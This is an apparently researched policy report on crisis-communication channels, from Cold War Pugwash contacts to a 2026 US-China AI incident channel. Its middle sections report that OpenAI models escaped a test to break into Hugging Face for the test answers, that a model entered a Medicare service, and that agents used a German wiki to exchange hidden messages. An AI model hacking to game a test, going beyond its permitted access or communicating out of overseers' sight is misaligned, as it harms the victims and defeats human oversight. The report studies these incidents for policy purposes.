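Official documents survive for another Pugwash contact, which the Americans code-named PENNSYLVANIA. In June 1967, French, American and Soviet participants met in Paris to discuss the Vietnam War. One of them was Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and government consultant. Two Frenchmen, Herbert Marcovich and Raymond Aubrac, agreed to take a message to North Vietnam. Its leader, Ho Chi Minh, was an old friend of Aubrac and godfather to his daughter.

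- **24 July** They arrived in Hanoi, where they met Ho and the prime minister, Pham Van Dong. Dong told them that talks could begin as soon as American bombing stopped, and that Washington need not announce the halt. Kissinger debriefed them in Paris.
- **11 August** President Johnson approved a reply. The United States would stop the bombing if this led promptly to productive talks, and it assumed that Hanoi would not take advantage of the halt.
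- **17–18 August** Kissinger passed this on. The Frenchmen thought one "if" in the text too conditional and suggested "with the understanding that". The US State Department agreed.
- **19 August** Johnson agreed to suspend bombing around Hanoi from 24 August, to protect the travellers and show that Kissinger spoke for the government.
- **20 August** American aircraft flew more than 200 sorties against North Vietnam, the most on any day of the war so far.
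- **21 August** Hanoi refused the two men visas. It refused again ten days later.
- **25 August** They asked Mai Van Bo, Hanoi's representative in Paris, to forward the message.

Washington had prepared for a refusal. Cooper (1967) noted in *Memorandum for the Record* that the fallback was delivery in Paris, and that a Norwegian diplomat would take the same text to Hanoi whichever way the Frenchmen delivered it. Without these alternatives, the channel would have depended on two visas and stopped on 21 August.

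Messages went back and forth until October, but no talks followed. Brigham, in *A Lost Chance for Peace in Vietnam*, blames the bombing, which he argues helped hard-liners in Hanoi defeat the officials who favoured negotiation. Hershberg, in *International Peace Initiatives*, thinks the North Vietnamese kept Washington hoping for talks while they prepared the Tet offensive of January 1968. The visa refusal came a day after the heaviest raids, which supports Brigham. But planning for the offensive had started that spring, so better timing would probably have led to a meeting at most.

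The contact clearly led Johnson to make much the same offer publicly, in a speech in San Antonio on 29 September. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had overseen the contact, later called it the foundation of the Paris peace talks that began in 1968. Nguyen Khac Huynh, a North Vietnamese foreign ministry official, agreed that it had encouraged colleagues who were planning for negotiations. Hershberg credits the contact with moving the process forward "only slightly". McNamara's memory was imperfect, since in a 1996 interview he placed the San Antonio speech in March 1968, after he had left office. Aubrac thought they had started too late, and in *Raymond Aubrac and Pugwash* (2012) he recalls Dong telling him that the effort would have succeeded a year earlier.

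According to *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 4*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War, Washington had few written messages from its intermediaries and had to rely on what each of them heard and wanted to hear. They all wanted the bombing to stop. Romanian envoys once reported a signal from Hanoi, then admitted there had been none. Marcovich and Aubrac relayed messages accurately because they were careful, and probably also because Kissinger gave them an agreed text.

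### Cover for official contacts

In a 1998 interview, York described a different use of Pugwash. The Soviet Union broke off relations with Israel in 1967, and York said the main contact between the two governments for the next five or six years was a series of secret meetings between Primakov and Shalheveth Freier, an Israeli scientist. They met at Pugwash events or used the events as an excuse to travel. Both governments had approved the meetings and used them to pass detailed messages.

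This account is one man's recollection, but if it is right, it is the closest of these cases to an incident channel during a diplomatic rupture. The channel worked because each man had his government's authority, so it was an official channel presented as an unofficial one.

York also believed that Pugwash discussions had influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* confirms that American and Soviet scientists met in Moscow under Pugwash auspices for three days in December 1967, but it cannot show how far officials relied on their discussions.

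### Retired officers from the United States and China

American sanctions after the Tiananmen crackdown had left official military contacts at a low point by the mid-1990s. In 1994 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private American organisation, sent four retired generals and admirals to China, led by McNamara. A regular series of meetings began in February 2008, when retired officers from both countries met at Sanya, on Hainan. The series, first called the Sanya Initiative, is now the US-China Military-to-Military Dialogue.

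Critics soon accused the American members of helping Beijing. The Washington Times (2008) reported that they planned to write articles countering critical coverage of China's armed forces. The newspaper had an interest because its own coverage was among the targets, but it was quoting the participants' report. The China-United States Exchange Foundation also helped fund the 2018 meeting, according to the EastWest Institute's *U.S.-China Sanya Initiative Dialogue* (2021). A group with such backing will struggle to convince a sceptical official that its warning is disinterested.

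The best-known success of US-China Track II is its part in General Milley's reassurance to Beijing in October 2020, but Freeman and McFarland do not identify the channels through which the Pentagon learned of Chinese fears. They mention the retired officers' dialogue only as a possible channel in a crisis. Other groups were also active, and Daniels (2020) describes a meeting that October where American, Chinese and Taiwanese participants discussed military tension around Taiwan.

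The Washington Times (2021) reports that the secretary of state, the national security adviser and the director of national intelligence at the time all said they had seen no sign of a war scare. But Responsible Statecraft (2021) reports that Beijing told military media, retired personnel and experts to avoid comments about the American election that might cause trouble. This suggests that Chinese leaders were anxious. It also suggests that any Chinese expert who raised the subject privately had permission, in which case the Pentagon was hearing from the Chinese government indirectly. The reassurance itself still went over the official military link.

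When Beijing cancelled military talks with Washington in August 2022, the dialogue between retired US and Chinese officers could not replace them, because it seems to have stopped meeting. It held its 10th meeting in October 2018 and its 12th in November 2023, but the EastWest Institute ran it only until 2020, according to Stimson Center's *The US-China Military-to-Military Dialogue*. The dialogue therefore seems to have gone about three years without meeting, a period that included both Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the Chinese balloon's flight over the United States.

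The Wire China reports that Track II dialogue in general declined during the first Trump administration and the pandemic. It revived as official relations were improving. In early November 2023, about six senior retired officers, including a former NATO commander, met Chinese counterparts in Beijing. The Stimson Center's *The US-China Military-to-Military Dialogue* (2024) gives the size of its own delegation that month as four, so there may have been two visits. Days later, the two presidents agreed at a summit to restore military talks. The retired officers may have helped Washington judge what Beijing would accept, but officials were preparing the summit anyway.

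### Dialogues about AI

The AI dialogue between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University began in 2019 and continued through the 2022 rupture in US-China relations. Its most tangible product is a shared glossary of AI terms, a modest result but one that an incident channel would need. Neither government has announced that it will use the glossary.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading computer scientists from China and the West, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The group first met in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines", such as a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice that September they urged states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, with measures such as incident reporting and contingency plans.

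The scientists' published statements show what they recommended, but their influence is harder to establish. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel two years after Venice, but by then there had been serious AI incidents and many think-tank proposals. The dialogues may have made the idea familiar to Chinese officials before they needed it.

Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that works with Brookings, wrote in September 2026 that experts were already discussing many of the technical questions in these meetings and that the main obstacles were political. Xiao called the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know most about frontier AI while governments have the power to act in a crisis. As a first step, Xiao proposed that agencies in both countries name emergency contact points for AI, which Track II participants could not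 do for them.

Unofficial work on crises continued in 2025 and 2026, though little of it has produced a public result on AI incidents. In October 2025 former officials and experts met in Guizhou, in southern China, to discuss preventing crises in the Indo-Pacific, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that a year later, at a public discussion at Brookings, Brookings' Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing". The two governments would begin by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and add more over time. Chan also stressed that official talks matter because they show that China's leaders have approved the subject. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety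 dialogue?* (2026) announced a further discussion for 23 November, on how the governments were setting up their dialogue and incident channel.

### Visas, permission and lost hosts

Governments can close unofficial channels too, as Hanoi did by refusing two visas. *The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue Convenes for the 28th Year* (Shingler, 2020) reports that North Korea did not attend a regional Track 1.5 meeting in July 2020. North Korea had cut its lines to Seoul a month earlier. The meeting was online because of the pandemic, so travel was no obstacle.

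Participants may also withdraw to protect themselves. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and that some need assurance that technical discussions will not harm their employers or make later travel harder. Xiao recommends meeting online or in third countries. This would remove the need for an American or Chinese visa, but a Chinese scientist would still need permission to take part.

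Track II also needs funders and organisers. Freeman and McFarland argue that independent institutions with close ties to the American government had a special legitimacy in exchanges with China. They cite the US Institute of Peace, which closed, and the Wilson Center, which the government has greatly reduced. Both used to work at the Institute of Peace, so they have a personal stake, but the three-year gap in the retired officers' series suggests that replacing a host can take a long time. Track II has continued since then, with the Guizhou meeting and the Brookings discussions, but these losses have made it more dependent on private organisations and donors.

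### Whether an unofficial contact could carry a warning

An unofficial contact can tell a government that the other side is frightened, as probably happened in 2020. Such a message stays useful for days or weeks, but a warning about a runaway AI system may be useful for only an hour. These cases give no evidence that Track II participants could deliver a warning that fast to someone with the power to act.

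Some AI scientists have one advantage over retired generals because they work at or advise the companies where an incident would start, so they may know what has happened before any official does. An American researcher could call a Chinese colleague from the safety dialogues, who would understand the problem at once. The colleague would then have to find an official willing to listen, and might face suspicion for taking the call. The American might be breaking company rules or export law.

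Such a call would be more useful alongside an official notification. A Chinese ministry that received a short message about a malfunction could ask its own scientists whether it was believable, and they could ask people they had known for years. For that to work in an emergency, the scientists would need advance permission to make the call, and an official who knew to expect their answer would need to be on duty.

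## How news of the 2026 AI incidents travelled

In mid-2026, AI models from the American frontier lab OpenAI got into other organisations' computers in at least two cases that later became public. One organisation was Hugging Face, whose services OpenAI already used, and the other was the government of Australia, a close American ally. Neither case involved a diplomatic rupture, so the two cases suggest how fast a warning travels when no government is trying to stop it.

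### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

- **27 June** A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced it to a test run and advised that the run did not need to stop.
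- **5–7 July** Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service, and took the service offline. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July and restarted the tests the next day.
- **11–13 July** The models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July** Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion that week, announced it publicly. It said it had told law enforcement agencies and did not know whose model was responsible.
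- **17 July** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data.
- **19 July** OpenAI received another alert about its test systems and saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- **20 July** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its models had stored elsewhere, and told Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible.
- **21 July** OpenAI announced this publicly.

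OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact for three days before either knew that OpenAI's models were the intruder. They worked it out by comparing evidence, and neither could have been sure alone. OpenAI had found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had been in a country whose government forbade such contact, its investigators would have had the OpenAI address but no innocent explanation for it.

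The victim's announcement came first and probably sped up what followed. Without it, OpenAI's responders would still have found some credentials on 20 July but might not have known they were connected to a serious breach. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

Most of this sequence comes from OpenAI's own account. The company brought in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofit research groups. But according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI set the terms of their review, limited it to roughly the week of the breach and gave them a few days in its offices.

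Governments hardly appear in the published accounts. Hugging Face did not name the law enforcement agencies it had told. OpenAI's public statement (2026) described its work with Hugging Face, the software's maker and outside advisers, but did not mention notifying any government. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

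A week later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident. It said it would keep notifying the owners of such services directly.

### Help from an open Chinese model

Hugging Face wanted an AI model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstruct what the intruder had done. It first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' computers. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, because a defender's requests to analyse attack code look much like an attacker's.

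Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no stolen credentials left its own systems. Delangue told the UN Security Council in September that the closed models were American and the open one was Chinese (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

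Delangue's company, Hugging Face, benefits from open models, so he had a reason to stress this. Its July notice was more cautious. It did not name the providers and said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders, which should make such refusals rarer.

The refusals were automatic and had nothing to do with politics, but a break in diplomatic relations could have the same effect. A government could order a company to cut off foreign customers, and a vetting programme would probably exclude a rival state's defenders anyway. Nobody can withdraw a model that a defender has already downloaded, and Hugging Face advises others to choose and check such a model before an incident.

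### The Medicare statistics service

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model researching spending on medicines got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds dates reported by the Guardian. Times are Australian.

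- **19 June, around 4–5 a.m.** The model entered the service. It was still 18 June in the United States, which is the date the Australian prime minister gave.
- **By 12 August** OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face breach.
- **10 September, 2:42 a.m.** OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public.
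- **11 September, 2:12 p.m.** Staff found the email in their daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September** Services Australia confirmed that the flaw was real and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security and intelligence agency.
- **About 19 September** The news reached the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.
- **22 September** Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details.
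- **23 September, US time** The story became public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calling the situation "obviously unacceptable".

Little of the delay was due to the inbox, which attracted much of the ridicule. OpenAI's email arrived 84 days after the event. The company took up to 55 days to notice what its model had done and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The message then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A contact point that answered at all hours would have saved most of those nine days, but the email would not have arrived any sooner.

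OpenAI also had a better route than a public inbox. Richard Marles, the deputy who was acting as prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September before the story broke, and says Altman did not mention the incident. It is unclear whether Altman knew of it, or whether the meeting came before the email. Either way, the company had access to the top of the Australian government and did not use it to make sure the warning arrived.

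OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its later public apology it wrote that the model had retrieved some. The report was late and still needed correcting, although the Frontier Model Forum may be right that short deadlines produce unreliable reports.

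OpenAI used its own thresholds to decide whether to tell the other Australian agencies whose sites its models had used. It notified the Victorian health department on 10 September and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September. It told the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare only on 24 September, after the story was public, because it thought the activity on the institute's site fell below its disclosure thresholds. OpenAI did not explain in its apology what those thresholds were. Italy's complaint about the nuclear accident convention, that whoever has the accident decides whether it is serious enough to report, applies here too.

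Outsiders still disagree about how serious the Medicare incident was. The Record examined old versions of the site and found that it may have been open to guests, so some of what the model did may have been allowed. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the event amounted to a hack. But The Record published its analysis before OpenAI gave its fuller account, and the analysis does not cover the retrieved credentials. OpenAI says the model did not access individual patients' records, but nobody has independently confirmed this.

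OpenAI told Hugging Face in July, nine days after the first compromise, but didn't tell Services Australia until September, after 84 days. OpenAI's goodwill probably hadn't declined in between, but Hugging Face had noticed the intruder and announced it, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing, so only OpenAI could start the conversation.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted to Australian lawmakers that the company had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). He promised changes including immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. This was one company's promise to one country, made after a parliamentary committee had called the company to account.

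### Where a lab's report goes

In both cases the victim learned the cause directly from OpenAI. A lab can also report through an industry body or to a regulator, and who hears first depends on the path.

| Path | First recipient | Timing | Does it reach a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Other member companies | Voluntary | No |
| California's SB 53 | State emergency services office | 15 days | No |
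| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State authorities | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The EU's AI Office | 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents | Yes, when the lab is not European |
| Chinese cyber security rules | Chinese authorities | Within hours for serious incidents | No |

The Forum's agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from people who misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. It lets companies compare information before an incident spreads, and a rival lab might recognise a problem faster than any ministry. But the Forum's members are all companies from one side of the US-China divide. A Chinese lab or a foreign government would learn of a problem only if a member separately chose to tell it.

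American law would probably not have required a report of either incident. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover events like these. California's law mostly requires a report only after serious harm, and neither breach is known to have hurt anyone. When a lab does report, the law lets state officials forward the report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but it makes no provision for telling the country where the damage is. The federal government could tell that country, but the California law does not require it to.

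China's rules set shorter deadlines, but they too require reports only to domestic authorities. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report a serious cyber security incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four hours. Because the rules cover network incidents, they might not apply to a model that misbehaved inside a lab without disrupting a network.

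The European reporting duty is the exception because it applies to companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. When an American lab complies, a foreign authority learns of the incident from the company, without needing the US government to pass it on.

For roughly two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki to exchange messages. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 of their edits. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had applied pressure. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when.

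Without the date of the report to Brussels, outsiders cannot tell whether the European reporting duty gave officials early warning or was met too late to be more than a formality. Meanwhile, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face breach. Ryan said the company had refused to answer. If the report to Brussels came before the press coverage, European officials knew more about an American company's failure than American legislators did.

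The duty has gaps. The AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the Medicare model was for internal use only, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply. The Commission also does not have to pass a report to the country affected. It may share confidential information with regulators outside Europe if they have signed a confidentiality agreement, which a rival state's regulators are unlikely to have done.

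### What stops a lab from warning a foreign lab

A lab could contact its foreign counterpart directly instead of going through governments. Four bodies of law make its lawyers nervous about doing so, and they most affect an American lab that wants to warn a Chinese one.

Labs face the same American export rules as the response teams in FIRST, so a lab can post a warning freely but may need a licence to send unpublished details to a foreign company. The Commerce Department's 2021 controls on hacking tools do not cover information that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to a cyber incident. That would help a lab whose model had broken into a foreign network. It does not remove the separate licence requirement for companies on the Entity List, to which the department added Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, in January 2025. Hugging Face could therefore download a Zhipu model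 to defend itself, but an American lab might need a licence to send Zhipu unpublished technical details about an attack.

Sanctions can forbid almost any service to a named person, company or country, however harmless. A short warning may well be lawful, but a lab may not want to wait until an emergency to check. FIRST suspended Huawei even though a temporary licence already covered some security work.

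Competition regulators can treat an exchange of confidential plans between rivals as a sign that they are coordinating prices or output. A message that a model has escaped is hard to interpret that way. The risk grows if the labs go on to discuss which models they will delay, though a serious incident may require that discussion. The Frontier Model Forum made its legal arrangements for its own members, so an outside lab cannot rely on them.

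The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lab that explains to a competitor how a model got out may reveal how it trains or tests its models, and without a confidentiality agreement it could lose that protection. These agreements take time to negotiate, so the labs would need to sign them before an incident.

Chinese labs also face rules, in effect since 2021, that forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished software flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese lab whose model had exploited such a flaw could tell the American company that wrote the software, but not the other foreign companies that use it. Alibaba's trouble over Log4j would discourage the lab from telling even the maker.

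Most of these laws restrict technical detail more than they restrict warnings. A message such as "One of our systems is out of control and may be in your network" contains no source code, no prices and hardly any trade secrets. The sender may worry more about liability. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when OpenAI identified itself, and Australia is investigating whether the Medicare incident broke the law. A lab's warning could be used as evidence against it, and none of the exemptions above prevents that.

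### What the labs asked of the Security Council

On 23 September, the day the Medicare story broke, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to the UN Security Council. Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that governments cooperate in stages, beginning with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to check each other's compliance, and later a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared incident reporting, and said that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

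Amodei's order could delay an alert system by many years, because checking another state's compliance with a weapons ban is among the hardest things that rival governments attempt. A short notification requires no such checks, and governments could start an alert system straight away with little more than a list of contacts. Putting it last makes more sense if the system is meant to trigger joint action, since states would then need to trust the alerts.

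Altman's request was closer to what an emergency needs, but his own company set a poor example of voluntary reporting that week. His request also left open who would have to report, and to whom. Pakistan's representative told the Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American controls on chip exports, and a reporting system run by the countries with the leading labs could meet the same objection.

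The American government was not ready for a global system either. The day before the Council met, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The administration preferred a bilateral arrangement with China. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found in mid-November that there was still no public statement of who would staff that channel or which incidents would count.

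## The US-China AI incident channel of 2026

The bilateral arrangement that the Trump administration preferred had a predecessor, which met once. In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to bring experts together to discuss the risks of AI, and the two delegations met in Geneva the following May, as Ruhl recounts. In 2026 the two governments went further and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by early December there was no public sign that anyone could send a message over it.

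### One meeting in Geneva

The White House's National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation to Geneva, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's internet regulator and its science, planning and industry ministries took part in supporting roles. Geopolitechs concludes that Washington saw the talks as a specialised way to manage AI risks, while Beijing saw them as part of a wider effort to steady the relationship, similar to the earlier climate talks. Beijing suspended those climate talks in protest in August 2022, so a similar dialogue on AI would be an obvious one to suspend in the next dispute.

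In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Beijing. The Chinese account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, indicated that there would be a second round of AI talks, but it never took place. In November Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a useful statement of principle, but it didn't specify what the two sides should tell each other or whom they should contact.

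Biden left office two months later. The Trump administration did not hold AI talks with China until September 2026, 20 months after it took office. Neither government seems to have formally ended the Geneva dialogue. It lapsed because the American officials who ran it left and their successors did not continue it.

### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks.

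Karson and Koh explain why both governments had become more interested. In the United States, Anthropic had released its Mythos model to only a limited group, which seems to have changed the administration's view of frontier AI and led to an executive order on overseeing it. In China, Xi had warned of "technological loss of control", and the 2025 national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

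The talks took 18 weeks to arrange. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The meeting was the eighth round of the two countries' trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place during this round, under the economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The ministry must have meant the first under that mechanism, since the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva.

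The subject had therefore moved from diplomats and security officials to trade negotiators, who were meeting regularly and had the attention of both presidents. This probably explains why the agreement came so quickly. The move also tied the AI talks to tariffs.

### Two versions of the agreement

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. The White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late the next day, and China published its own on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both accounts.

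| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the forum | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on establishing it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

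"Super intelligence" is Trump's own replacement for "artificial intelligence", a term he dislikes. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese version does not use it in the passage on AI.

If the new term means the same as the old one, the two versions agree. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and nobody has described the OpenAI model that got into the Australian Medicare service that way. An American official who took the term literally could decide that a similar intrusion in China was not an SI incident and need not go over the channel, while a Chinese official reading the other version would expect to hear about it. A one-sentence shared definition would settle this. Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence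 again in November without going into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Each version covers the channel in a single sentence. The governments agreed to establish it but did not say by when. The only date in either version applies to the dialogue.

### What each side wanted from November

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). Her ministry had announced the dialogue in May but apparently did not run it.

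A fuller account of Chinese aims came that month from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, in an article that Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduced. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side had told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The article listed three topics:

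- how to classify AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control;
- which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if a government fails to report;
- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI, and other countries more of a voice.

Treasury Secretary Bessent set out the American aims in a speech on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. China's published summary had mentioned neither subject. In October, Wang Yi had called for the two countries to discuss rules and standards that could apply globally, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls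 for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

The two agendas overlapped most clearly on incidents. An anonymous source quoted by Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked account, wanted consequences for a government that did not report them, while Bessent spoke only of a direct way for either government to alert the other. The stricter idea came from the Chinese side, which is a little surprising given how often Beijing has left American calls unanswered. The source may have been testing an idea in public, and the quote is weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators would accept.

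### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and agreed on what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails" for AI. Neither side published a list of them. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

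This would go much further than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it rests on Bessent's account of the talks. Its only bearing on the channel is that an officer who had kept control of a weapon might be better able to explain what it had done.

The United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. A scandal over the American chip company Nvidia also hung over the trip, according to Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*. The meeting went ahead anyway, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the AI talks can withstand an ordinary trade quarrel when both presidents want them to continue.

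It is harder to tell whether the promised dialogue took place. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin, appeared a week before the end of November with a caption that still described the next round as set for that month. There seems to be no public report of a separate meeting by early December. Either government could count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, but neither has said it does.

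The channel's status is just as unclear. Neither government has announced contact points, a test or a first message. They may have exchanged contacts privately, as governments often do, but a US frontier lab that discovered a problem today would not know which office in its own government could notify Beijing.

### What the public documents leave open

The two gaps that EconoTimes identified, staffing and the threshold for an alert, lead to several others.

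- **Staff.** Bessent negotiated the channel, but a treasury department has no obvious reason to keep AI specialists on duty at night. Neither government has named an agency for the job.
- **Threshold.** Officials speak of "serious" incidents without saying whether that means deaths, damage, a stolen model or a model that has merely got out of its test environment.
- **Whose incidents.** Bessent described alerts about incidents involving the sending government's own models. That leaves out a government that sees an attack on its networks and does not know the source, and one that spots a runaway system from a third country.
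- **Duty to reply.** Nothing published obliges the receiver to acknowledge a message.
- **Follow-up.** The published texts include no provision for questions, technical exchanges or a later review.
- **Role for labs.** The texts do not mention companies at all, although a warning would usually have to start with one.

Whose incidents a channel covers is easy to overlook. The 1971 US-Soviet nuclear agreement covers what each side detects as well as its own accidents. If a channel covers only a government's own failures, every message is an admission, and governments have been reluctant to make admissions.

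### Three designs

Before the summit, researchers at American institutions had proposed ways to fill in these details, and their designs would require different things of the two governments.

| | Ruhl, June 2024 | Karson and Koh, July 2026 | Godek and Elmgren, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A new hotline, or an agreement to use existing ones for AI | A dedicated line for notices | A standing dialogue with subgroups |
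| Model | The 1963 hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement | Practice in nuclear, cyber and public health work | The MMCA, the military maritime talks |
| Scope | Civilian and military systems | Shared risks, leaving out attacks blamed on a state | Risks and incidents, civilian and military |
| Obligation | Written duties to notify | Voluntary | Procedures for the dialogue to work out |
| Labs | No stated role | In contact through a technical agency | Seats in the subgroups |

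Ruhl begins with the need for fast communication. For example, if an American drone malfunctioned or lost touch with its swarm in the South China Sea, the Pentagon would want to tell China at once that the drone's behaviour was unintended. An AI version of the 1971 agreement would commit each side to giving such notices, and it could avoid delicate subjects such as chip controls. Ruhl also suggests advance notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI, by analogy with the 1971 rule on missile launches.

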